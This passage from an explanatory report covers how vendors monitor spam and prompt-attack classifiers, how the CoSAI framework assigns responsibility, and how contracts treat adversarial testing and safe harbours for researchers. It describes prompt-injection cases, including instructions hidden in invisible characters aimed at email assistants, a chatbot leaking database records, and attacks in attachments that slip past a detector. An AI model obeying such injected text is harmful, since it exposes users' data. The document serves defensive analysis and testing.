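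If something goes wrong, the operator switches those mailboxes back to the old model, which it has kept ready. It must also rescore the mail that the new model handled, because switching models doesn't move legitimate messages out of the junk folder. Email filters have an advantage because the operator can remove a missed attack after delivery, ideally before anyone opens it.

### RETVec in Gmail

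Google's upgrade of Gmail's spam filter is a rare case in which a vendor has published results from live use. Google replaced the filter's text vectorizer, the component that turns words into numbers for the classifier (Google, 2023). Spammers exploit this step with misspellings and with lookalike or invisible characters. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the replacement in *RETVec*. It encodes a word's characters and can pass them through a small model that represents the word as 256 numbers. The researchers trained that model on pairs of words so that typos and deliberate alterations would have less effect on the result.

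Google tested RETVec internally for about a year and reports that the new component improved spam detection by 38% over the baseline, reduced the false-positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the filter's use of Google's specialised processors by 83%. Google gives no detection rate from before or after the change, so readers can't tell how much spam still gets through.

Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18%. If *d* is the old detection rate and both figures describe the same messages, then

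1 − 1.38d = 0.82 × (1 − d),

which gives a detection rate of about 32% before the upgrade and 44% after it. That can't describe Gmail as a whole if, as *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) repeats, Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google may have measured the improvement on difficult messages only, or used different messages for the two figures. Outsiders can test RETVec itself, because Google published the code, but they can't repeat the comparison inside Gmail.

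### Phishing by language models, and text aimed at them

Vendors agree that criminals now use language models to write phishing emails, but their estimates of how common this is vary widely. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026) says that AI-generated spear phishing, which targets particular people, rose from 2.8% to 13.9% of all phishing during 2025. StrongestLayer saw signs of AI help in about 45% of its sample. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports that 83% of phishing emails use AI content in some way, a figure cited by the security company Kaseya. These vendors count different things in different samples, and all of them sell protection against the threat they are measuring.

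For monitoring, the variety of the messages matters more than who or what wrote them. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports Cofense's finding that 76% of the web addresses used to start infections in 2025 appeared only once across its customers. A list of known bad addresses is little help against these, but 94% of them reused infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* reports that almost 150 sender domains accounted for 96% of the flagged mail in the hidden-character campaign Microsoft described. Operators should therefore log where a message came from as well as its text score. Cofense also classed 18% of malicious emails as conversational, with no link or attachment to check, and says detecting these depends heavily on behaviour, analysis after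 delivery and human review.

Other emails target the recipient's AI assistant, as in EchoLeak. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* describes hiding instructions to the assistant in invisible characters as a recurring method over the past year. Assistants can also perform badly when they act as the phishing filter. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), language-model email agents failed more than 97% of the time under some configurations, compared with roughly 9% to 20% for people in simulated phishing tests. The researchers had optimised those configurations to cause failures, so this is a worst-case rate. It still shows that operators who rewrite an assistant's instructions should compare the new version with the old and release it in stages, as carefully as they would a new model.

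### What vendors and customers can see

In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft (2026) observed an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is an average of 1.6 users per organisation, too few for most customers to recognise a campaign, but Microsoft could see it and block the remaining messages for all customers.

Customers know things the vendor doesn't, such as whether an employee paid a false invoice or whether a strange request really came from a supplier. They can report attacks the filter missed, and one customer's report can help protect the others. Microsoft (2026) also expects customers to teach their staff about phishing and to configure essential security settings. Proofpoint told its customers that they could remove the exposed scores from their email headers, although many used the scores to see how the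 filter was working.

Customers also decide which exceptions to make, such as for a supplier whose genuine invoices the filter has blocked. These exceptions carry the same risk as exempting trusted sources from Prompt Shields. AegisAI says 72.6% of the successful AI-written attacks in its study passed the checks that confirm which domain an email came from, because the attackers had taken over legitimate accounts. In StrongestLayer's sample, 77% of attacks failed those checks and still reached inboxes. StrongestLayer attributes this to lenient settings, which most organisations keep to avoid blocking legitimate senders whose email is badly configured. Customers should therefore give each exception an expiry date and include excepted messages in their audits.

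### Monitoring a prompt-attack detector

Operators of prompt-attack detectors can follow the same steps, but with less evidence. Prompts may contain medical questions, contracts or source code, and an operator may have promised not to keep them. An operator that logs only scores can see that the scores have shifted but not whether the prompts were attacks. Customers could audit samples on their own systems and return only the counts, such as three attacks among 500 prompts the detector let through.

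User reports help less with jailbreaks and prompt injections than with email spam and phishing. Someone who writes a jailbreak won't report that it worked, and the victim of an indirect injection may never see the hidden text. An operator also can't always undo a missed attack, because an agent may already have sent a confidential file.

Attacks may also be too rare for random audits to catch reliably. If one passed prompt in 100,000 is an attack, an audit of 2,000 will find none about 98% of the time. The operator could then conclude only that fewer than about 150 in 100,000 are attacks.

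Rajesh Khanna Bolloju's 2026 talk on a prompt-security classifier, listed in SecWest's programme, describes how his team dealt with a shortage of labelled attacks. The team had almost none at first, so it generated harmful prompts with various goals and disguises and used an automated judge to check the labels. Once the classifier was live, the team had AI agents attack it continuously, and retrained it on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts it had wrongly blocked. The team releases a new model only if its detection rate does not fall and its false positives stay within a set limit.

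For example, suppose the old model catches 900 of 1,000 test attacks, and the operator allows at most 50 false alarms on 10,000 harmless prompts. A retrained model catches 930 attacks but raises 62 false alarms, so the operator doesn't release it. With a higher threshold, the retrained model catches 905 attacks and raises 45 false alarms, so it catches more than the old model and stays within the false alarm limit. The operator should also check each type of attack separately.

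Bolloju says the agents found confident misses and wrongly blocked prompts that the team's ordinary test metrics had not shown. They also produced so many findings that sorting out the false ones became a separate problem. The talk's summary describes the procedure but gives no detection or false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works. The old model missed every attack in the collection of confirmed misses, so almost any retrained model will do better on that collection. The agents have to attack the new model afresh before release to test whether it is harder to beat.

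## A proposal for dividing the work: the CoSAI shared-responsibility framework

Bolloju's team built, attacked and retrained its own classifier, so it was clear who was responsible for testing. Many companies instead assemble an application from a language model, a detector and a cloud platform from different suppliers. In its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, proposes a way to settle in advance who is responsible for each part. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May.

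Bill Stout, Doyin Awofodu and Christopher Lawson edited the framework and share the main credit for it. Contributors and reviewers include staff of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell. These companies sell many of the components for which the framework assigns responsibility, and the credits list no bank, hospital or other typical buyer. CoSAI (2026) notes in its announcement that its members may not share the views in the document. The framework is voluntary and isn't a technical standard.

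### Layers, roles and the one-party rule

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers, two more than Microsoft's model. The last column shows whom CoSAI lists as accountable where it sets out the evidence each layer should produce.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Policies, regulation and decisions about use | Customer organisation |
| AI information | Data that the system learns from or reads | Customer organisation and model provider |
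| AI application | The software that people use | Application developer and agentic provider |
| AI platform | Services that host and run models | Platform provider and model provider |
| AI model provider | Training and supply of the model | Model provider |

The framework also describes eight roles: the model provider, the platform provider, the service that runs the model, the agentic provider (which supplies software for building and running agents), the application developer, the data provider, the users, and the people who govern the system's use. One company can fill several of these roles. The detailed tables group them into five columns.

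CoSAI's central principle is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity". When two parties share a task, each may leave it to the other, and after an attack each can blame the other. But three of the five layers in the framework's table have two accountable parties. For agents that work with little or no supervision, the agentic provider and the application developer share accountability. A worse problem is that a summary matrix gives every layer contradictory labels for customers that rent only infrastructure. It marks each layer as both "customer-owned", which the legend defines as having no default controls from the provider, and "provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates the layer.

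CoSAI doesn't define "accountable", "responsible" or "support", the terms it uses in its tables. It refers to RACI, a common management scheme whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. In RACI, one or more responsible parties do the work, and a single accountable party answers for the result. "Support" presumably means giving help or information to whoever does the work. In *CoSAI Wizards*, an interactive guide based on a draft of the framework, Stout groups "responsible" and "support" under the heading "shared". In its announcement, CoSAI promises one "responsible" party for each component, although RACI allows several.

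The difference between "accountable" and "responsible" matters for anything with an adjustable threshold. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems and the customer organisation responsible for them. Suppose the customer's staff raise a detector's threshold because it blocks too many emails, and an attack then gets through. In the usual sense of the two terms, the staff did the work but the developer must answer for the result. A developer would have good reason to refuse this arrangement unless it could also control the threshold.

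### The chatbot example

CoSAI illustrates its rule with an incident in which a prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. Each of four parties is accountable for something different:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, a description of the model's abilities and limits.
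- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, the checks on input, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could read, and having a procedure for incidents.

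Investigators can then ask which control failed and who has to repair it. This works well when one control has clearly failed. For example, if the developer gave the chatbot access to the whole database when it needed only order numbers, the developer has to restrict that access.

The framework works less well when every party has kept its promises. Suppose the model provider discloses in the model card that the model follows some injected instructions, the guardrail catches 95% of attacks as advertised, and the chatbot needs personal data to do its job. An attack from the remaining 5% can succeed without anyone having broken a commitment. CoSAI doesn't specify how well any control has to perform, and a model provider could argue that it met its obligation by publishing the weakness.

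An appendix extends the example by assigning responsibility for each kind of text that reaches the model. The customer is always responsible for what users type. For retrieved documents, which can carry indirect injections, the customer is responsible on rented infrastructure and the application developer is responsible in finished software. On a platform, CoSAI lists responsibility for these documents as "shared", although its rule is supposed to prevent that arrangement.

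### Where a bought-in detector belongs

To test the framework, suppose that the insurer from the section on Prompt Guard this time has an email assistant built by a software company, which buys the detector from a separate vendor. None of the eight roles describes a company that supplies only a detector, and the tables have no row for one, though at least three of the existing rows could apply.

| Row in the framework | Layer | Model provider | Application developer | Customer organisation |
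|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Information | Accountable | Support | Responsible |
| Model safety and security systems | Platform | Accountable | Support | Not involved |
| Application safety systems | Application | Support | Accountable | Responsible |

If the detector counts as content filtering, a model provider is accountable for a missed injection and the insurer does the filtering. If it counts as a model safety system, the insurer has no role. If it counts as an application safety system, the software company is accountable. After an incident, each party would have a motive to prefer a row that makes another party accountable.

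The first two rows also don't specify which model provider is meant. CoSAI uses the term for anyone who develops, trains or tunes models, including specialised ones. The detector is a model, so its vendor is a model provider. The supplier of the language model that the detector protects is also one, and may not know that the insurer uses a detector.

The framework is more consistent when it divides responsibility by how the customer obtained the detector. For finished software, CoSAI assigns content filtering, guardrails and safety systems to the provider. On a platform, the provider supplies "basic guardrails" and the customer is responsible for the application's safety systems. On rented infrastructure, the customer is responsible for guardrails. A company that runs Prompt Guard on rented machines would therefore be responsible for it, which agrees with Meta's licence. Under the content-filtering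 row, however, Meta would still be accountable.

A defender of the framework could reply that a detector involves several activities, each with its own accountable party. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, argues that the one-party rule holds only if activities are divided finely enough. When one company hosts an application and another runs the model behind it, he treats platform uptime and model availability as separate activities. In the insurer's case, the detector's vendor would be accountable for how well the classifier labels text and for disclosing its weaknesses. The software company would be accountable for what the detector scans, where the threshold is set, and what happens after a flag. The insurer would decide how much risk and delay to accept, and each party would test its own component.

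This is probably the best way to use the framework, because it matches what each party can change. Only the vendor can retrain a detector that it keeps on its own servers, and only the software company can make the assistant scan another source of text. But CoSAI's tables don't contain this division, so the insurer and its suppliers would have to agree on it in writing before anything went wrong.

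### Who tests the join

CoSAI lists adversarial testing at the model, platform and application layers. The model provider is clearly responsible for testing at the model layer. CoSAI calls for red teaming at the other two layers but doesn't name who should do it. All three entries describe testing against "known" attack vectors, so a vendor could comply by running only static tests, from which Nasr and colleagues learned little about attackers who adapt.

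The assembled application can fail even if every party tests its own component properly. Suppose the detector's vendor finds that its product catches 95% of injections. The language model's supplier finds that the model follows 10% of the injections it receives. The software company confirms that the assistant discards every flagged email. If whether the detector misses an injection is unrelated to whether the model follows it, about 5 of 1,000 attacks should succeed.

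But the assistant extracts text from attachments only after the detector has scanned the email. If 200 of the 1,000 attacks arrive in attachments, all 200 reach the model unscanned. The detector misses 40 of the other 800, so the model receives 240 attacks and follows about 24 of them, nearly five times the expected number. None of the three tests would have revealed the fault, because it comes from the order in which the software company connected the parts.

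The CoSAI framework has no row for testing the whole application. The closest is "integration security", for which the application developer is accountable. The developer is a sensible choice because it can see how the parts fit together. The customer's governance staff are another candidate, because the framework expects them to evaluate how well security measures work throughout a system's life. The platform layer has an entry for "AI system adversarial testing", but a cloud provider may not know which emails an insurer's assistant is supposed to refuse.

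The framework treats checking a control as a separate job from building it. CoSAI supplies prompts that organisations can give a language model to fill in their responsibility tables. One prompt includes a request for the "control verification owner" for risks that include prompt injection. This is the right question, but the language model would choose the answer, and two companies with the same system could get different answers. The framework's adoption timetable also includes "vendor coordination testing" and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. Neither necessarily involves attacking the running application.

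Outside researchers have run into a similar gap. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) appeared in April, the month before CoSAI's board approved the framework. It describes how its researchers reported flaws to AI vendors and were almost always told that the flaws weren't the vendor's problem. The vendors limited their security programmes to the model itself and treated prompt injection as out of scope. CoSAI's framework would improve on this by making model providers accountable for how susceptible their models are, but a researcher who finds a flaw in the way several suppliers' parts fit together would still have to guess whom to tell.

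### The evidence vendors should hand over

CoSAI wants every assignment to produce evidence that somebody can check, and it sets a minimum for each type of vendor. Model providers should supply model cards, training data documentation, bias evaluations, red-team results and an inventory of software components. Platform providers should supply incident-handling commitments and a summary of penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. They should also provide customers with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period. Suppliers of finished AI software should provide whatever applies to their product. A separate workbook contains the detailed requirements.

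For a detector, "red-team results" could range from Anthropic's bounty reports, which count queries and hours, to a few dozen handwritten prompts. The insurer should ask which version and threshold the testers attacked, how often the detector flagged harmless text at that threshold, and whether testers could revise failed attacks. A platform's penetration-test summary may cover only servers and user accounts, with no attempt to mislead a classifier.

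Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) makes the related complaint that companies have no standardised way to assess the security of the models underlying the AI products they buy. It proposes a standard report like the ones auditors already write about cloud services. CoSAI lists the documents for buyers to request, but buyers would still have trouble comparing two vendors that tested against different attacks.

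The framework also leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and internal policy when a party fails to meet its responsibilities. CoSAI advises organisations to cover both in their contracts at each boundary between layers. The insurer wouldn't be entitled to compensation just because a table lists the detector's vendor as accountable.

### Two other schemes for the same duty

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix on 22 June 2026. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, where a control is a measure or procedure that reduces a risk. The Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) divides the work among model providers, application providers, suppliers of orchestrated services, AI customers and cloud providers.

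The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is more specific about testing than CoSAI's framework. It says model providers should run both white-box and black-box tests for weaknesses in their models. Model providers and application providers should both review their models' security at least twice a year and report on testing at least once a year. Under the guidelines, only a model's provider is responsible for making it more robust, because this requires access to the weights. A provider that patches a model should repeat its adversarial tests and notify the companies that depend on the model of any change that matters to them.

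Another control calls for periodic "penetration testing by independent third parties". Under the accompanying guidance, all five types of organisation should have these tests done at set intervals and after major changes. Model, application and orchestrated-service providers also need an independent assessment at least once a year, which should include adversarial testing "where applicable". The Cloud Security Alliance also has a separate guardrails control for all five types, under which each organisation appoints a team to review whether its guardrails work.

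Under these deliberately overlapping controls, the vendor, the software company and the insurer would each have to arrange penetration tests and review guardrails for the insurer's detector. That makes it less likely that the connection between their systems goes untested, but each organisation could assume that another had tested it, which is the risk CoSAI wanted to remove. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) reduces that risk somewhat by making application providers both "responsible and accountable" for controls in the products they offer.

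*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard from the standards body ETSI, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It mainly distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who put it into service in their own organisation. A company can be both.

Developers must ensure that everything they release has been security tested. System operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", with the developers' support. Both developers and operators "should use independent security testers" with relevant skills. ETSI also recommends that developers share their findings with operators and test each major update as if it were a new model.

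| | CoSAI framework | AI Controls Matrix | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Model providers test their models; no named party at the platform and application layers | Model and application providers assess adversarial threats; all parties arrange penetration tests | Developers test what they release; system operators test before deployment |
| When | No general schedule, but red teaming at least quarterly for fully autonomous agents | Security reviews at least twice a year; penetration tests at set intervals and after major changes | Before release and before deployment; again after major updates, as a recommendation |
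| Independent testers | No general requirement | Required for penetration tests and the yearly assessment | Recommended |

ETSI's standard is the clearest about who tests the join. The insurer must test the assistant before deployment because it is putting the assistant into service, and the software company must help. For the detector, the standard also requires an organisation to assess the AI-specific risks of using an outside component and to rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use. An insurer that chose Prompt Guard therefore couldn't rely only on Meta's detection rate of 97.5%.

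It is not entirely clear who the operator is, because ETSI's definition also covers a business that deploys a system for a client under contract. If the software company installs and maintains the assistant, both it and the insurer may be operators, and they would need to agree on who runs the test. None of the testing provisions described here from the three schemes sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate, so a company could follow all of them and still deploy a weak detector.

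### Adoption and criticism

There is little public evidence that companies use CoSAI's framework. CoSAI has an interest group on shared responsibility, and Stout's guide makes the tables easier to consult, but both come from people involved in the project. Chuvala's mapping, published on 13 June 2026, is an outside attempt to apply the framework to a real supplier. Chuvala sells consulting on the subject and states that neither CoSAI nor Anthropic endorses the mapping.

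Chuvala assigns output filtering to the customer when the customer builds an application on Claude, and to Anthropic when the customer buys the finished product, which agrees with the framework's division by type of service. But he misreports the framework's five tiers of human intervention. CoSAI's tiers run from mild automated guidance to an emergency shutdown, while his run from human approval before every action to an audit afterwards. If an experienced security consultant can make this mistake, two suppliers negotiating over a detector may well read the tables differently too.

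The other schemes have more institutional support. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the assessment and audit materials in the matrix's new version as more important than the additional controls. European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard EN 304 223 as a national standard. Estonia's edition has been valid since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia has also adopted the standard. National publication makes a standard easier to cite in a contract, but it doesn't show that anyone follows it when testing detectors.

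Some critics doubt that any such scheme can settle who is responsible for prompt injection. *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*, an article about such schemes in general by the security vendor PointGuard AI, points out that an injection can involve the model's design, the application's logic and the input checks at once. CoSAI's chatbot example partly answers this by making the model provider accountable for the model's design and the application developer for the logic and the checks. The objection is harder to answer when a flaw exists only in the combination of these parts, as with the insurer's attachments. CoSAI plans to add components in minor versions of the framework, so it could add a row for attacking the assembled application and make one party accountable for it.

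## What vendors' contracts permit and promise

CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to contracts, so what a vendor owes a customer when a detector fails depends on their contract. Under most standard contracts, the vendor owes very little. OpenAI's agreement for business customers and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* specify no detection rate, and OpenAI also forbids customers to bypass its safeguards, which makes it harder for them to measure the rate themselves.

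Microsoft spreads its terms over several documents. Its Security Testing Rules of Engagement apply to customers, the testers they hire and outside researchers, and a separate code of conduct covers its AI services for business. "Not stated" in the table refers only to the documents in the top row. Microsoft and Anthropic both attach further policies to their contracts, which may add other rules.

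| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon Web Services and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Testing rules, undated; AI code of conduct, April 2025 | Services Agreement, May 2025 | Commercial Terms of Service, undated | Not checked |
| May the customer attack the classifier? | Yes, in its own part of the cloud; unclear for Copilot | No; it may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Not stated; it may not "reverse engineer" the services | Not checked |
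| Does the vendor promise a detection rate? | Not stated | Not stated; the services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" | Not stated; the services come "as is" | Not checked |
| Must it share test results or allow an audit? | Not stated | It shares a general security audit report once a year; classifier tests not stated | Not stated | Not checked |
| Must it announce changes to the classifier? | Not stated | Only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality" | Not stated | Not checked |
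| Who bears the loss from a successful attack? | Not stated; separate purchase terms apply | Mostly the customer | Mostly the customer | Not checked |

### What the standard terms are worth

OpenAI promises only that its services will match their documentation, so a customer could hold it to a detection rate only if the documentation stated one. OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee that it will correct defects. It may also change beta services without notice, and it accepts no liability for them.

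OpenAI's yearly audit report is of limited use to someone buying a classifier. An independent auditor examines the company's security policies and controls, but the agreement doesn't require the auditor to attack a classifier. The customer must also keep the report confidential.

The rule on updates is also open to interpretation. Suppose OpenAI retrains a detector and its detection rate falls from 95% to 90%. Twice as many attacks now get through, but OpenAI could argue that the service still does everything it did before. If OpenAI sends a notice, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. The customer has the same right if OpenAI seriously weakens its security measures as a whole, but the five days then run from the update, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to tell anyone. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms, but that commitment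 doesn't cover changes to its classifiers.

Both companies generally limit what they owe to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If an insurer paid $60,000 in that period and an attack cost it $2 million, it would normally recover at most 3% of its loss, and only after showing that the vendor had broken the contract.

If a policyholder whose data leaked sued the vendor, the insurer might even have to cover the claim. OpenAI's customers must cover claims that other people bring against OpenAI over the customers' own applications. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they submit, which would presumably include an email containing an injection, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach. The limit of 12 months' fees doesn't apply to these obligations.

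The vendors are more generous about copyright, but with conditions on the use of their filters. OpenAI's *Service Terms* don't cover a copyright claim over a model's output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant "filtering or safety features". Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* likewise lists safeguards that customers must switch on, and describes Prompt Shield as one of Azure OpenAI's content filters. A customer that turns off filters to test how the model behaves without them should keep that test separate from its live product.

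### A duty to test and a ban on bypassing safeguards

Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers to ensure that applications built on its AI services are "tested thoroughly, continuously". Testing a safeguard thoroughly requires trying to get round it, but under Microsoft's AI documentation, customers can't circumvent Copilot's safety filters or "attempt to manipulate metaprompts", the standing instructions Microsoft gives the model.

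Microsoft has largely removed this conflict for customers who build their own applications. In its testing rules, the company encourages attempts to break out of an AI system's boundaries, including "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt" (the standing instructions). Testers must work in their own tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud set aside for one customer, or have explicit permission from the system's owner.

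The code of conduct also makes an exception for customers who submit or generate otherwise forbidden text to evaluate their own safety systems or to test Microsoft's generative AI. They may use any harmful output only for internal evaluation and reporting, so a customer that published samples would lose the exception. Microsoft says that sending harmful text to Azure AI Content Safety, the service that includes Prompt Shields, isn't a violation in itself.

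In June 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring customers to get approval before testing, but only for Azure. Azure's documentation for China still requires approval and at least seven days' notice, because a test can be "indistinguishable from a real attack", but the same page also states that customers don't need advance approval.

Microsoft's position on testing Copilot is harder to work out. Its testing rules cover its productivity tools and AI services, which seem to include Copilot, so they encourage something that the AI documentation forbids. But the rules also state that the terms of purchase still apply, and the exception in the code of conduct lifts only the code's own restrictions. Microsoft probably wants to ban misuse and allow honest testing, but a Copilot customer planning a serious test should still get this confirmed in writing. Microsoft also supplies a free attack toolkit, PyRIT,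 but that doesn't amount to permission to use it on every product.

Microsoft also limits the tests it permits. It forbids automated testing that generates "excessive traffic" but doesn't give a number. An adaptive search like the one Nasr and colleagues ran, with up to 800 queries on each of 80 scenarios, could send 64,000 queries, and a customer can't tell from the rules whether that is too many. Testers must also stop and report a flaw once they have shown it exists. They could show that an injection makes an agent send one test email, but they couldn't then explore what else the agent could reach. Microsoft offers a "Bounty Legal Safe Harbor" to people who test in good faith, but reserves the right to respond to anything that looks malicious, whatever the tester intended.

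OpenAI's agreement has no comparable exception for testing. OpenAI may suspend a customer's service if the customer bypasses a safety mitigation, and the customer also loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. At the same time, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether the model's answers suit the customer's purpose.

An insurer that puts its own copy of Prompt Guard in front of an OpenAI model can presumably attack Prompt Guard alone without breaking the agreement, but it would learn little about the assistant as a whole. If it tests Prompt Guard and the model together, a successful attack might bypass OpenAI's safeguards as well as the insurer's.

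Anthropic's commercial terms don't mention adversarial testing. They allow Anthropic to suspend a customer if Anthropic reasonably believes someone is attacking its services, and a test could easily look like an attack.

Both companies do permit attacks by people they select. Anthropic runs the bounties described earlier. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a network of outside red teamers whom OpenAI vets and commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chooses who gets each job.

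CyberScoop also quotes Anthropic's policy on reporting security flaws, which allows only actions "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing with it. These programmes don't give an ordinary customer permission to attack its own application.

### The case for protecting independent testers

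Customers can try to negotiate terms, but an independent researcher usually has only an ordinary account and the terms that came with it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues review the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere, and argue that rules written to deter criminals also deter people who want to report flaws.

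"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. Its example is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he showed that its image generator could reproduce existing work. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

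Much of the remaining evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence leaves out anyone who never started such work because of the risk. Their account therefore shows that suspensions happen, but not how often they happen or how much research the terms have prevented.

People who spoke to Longpre and colleagues said the uncertainty may lead some testers to pick harmless topics over important ones, or to share their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues also observed that much of the work concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, which researchers can attack on their own computers without losing an account. Deployed products that millions of people use may therefore get less scrutiny than they should.

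Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted work. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

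Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts suspended wrongly. In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

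They think it matters most that the company not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to rely on its goodwill.

A safe harbour is only a promise not to sue, so it wouldn't give outsiders the deeper access they often need to find out which safeguard refused a request.

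### The vendors' concern about misuse

Vendors have good reason to be cautious, since a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterwards. Anyone who used a jailbreak to cause harm, or published it without following the reporting rules, couldn't claim the protection.

This is a strong answer for the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine the whole episode before deciding. It works less well for the technical safe harbour, because a criminal whose account the vendor has agreed not to suspend could do the damage before anybody reviewed it. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used accounts exempt from bans, which suggests that such an exemption could be valuable to an attacker.

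Longpre and colleagues accept that a company may need to review some researchers in advance, but they don't want it to decide who is approved. They suggest that universities, nonprofits or a US government research programme approve people and give them traceable access keys. The approving body would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. They acknowledge that a company could still undermine this by working with only a few friendly institutions.

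### Safe harbours adopted since 2024

Some companies have taken partial steps. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after reading a draft of the earlier paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Anthropic created its bounty for universal jailbreaks. Cohere permits "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers report what they find, but makes no explicit legal promise.

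Klyman and colleagues still found that no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection. They wrote that company policies didn't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. They want lawmakers to require safe harbours if companies won't adopt them, and note that the European Union already protects independent research on social media platforms.

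Older safe harbours were written for hackers who break into computers, and their wording may not fit an attack on a classifier. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing of a "security flaw or vulnerability". If a researcher rewords a harmful request until IBM's Granite detector labels it safe, IBM could treat the wrong label as a vulnerability or as an ordinary classification error. Microsoft owns GitHub, but Microsoft's testing rules don't cover it. GitHub promises not to sue over good-faith violations of its own bounty policy and grants a limited exemption from its site rules.

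In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard statement for AI. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them. The accompanying guide, *Safe Harbor*, explicitly includes "safety bypasses", which OpenAI's business agreement forbids.

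HackerOne's guidance also addresses the complaint about sole discretion. Under it, a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith should look to established best practice, and the company can't withdraw protection retroactively. New HackerOne customers get its older safe harbour for security research by default but have to switch on the one for AI. In its announcement, HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter of the AI safe harbour. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more companies inviting tests through its platform.

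The statement applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious limitation for products built from several suppliers' parts. If the software company behind the insurer's assistant adopts it, researchers may attack the assistant, but the company can't permit them to attack the language model or a detector that other vendors run. A realistic injection has to pass through all three. HackerOne's commitments also don't include keeping a tester's account open, so they mainly cover the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed.

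### What a negotiated contract can add

A large customer may be able to negotiate changes to the vendor's standard terms. Anthropic's, for example, allow amendments that both sides sign. A small customer will usually have to accept the standard terms or buy elsewhere.

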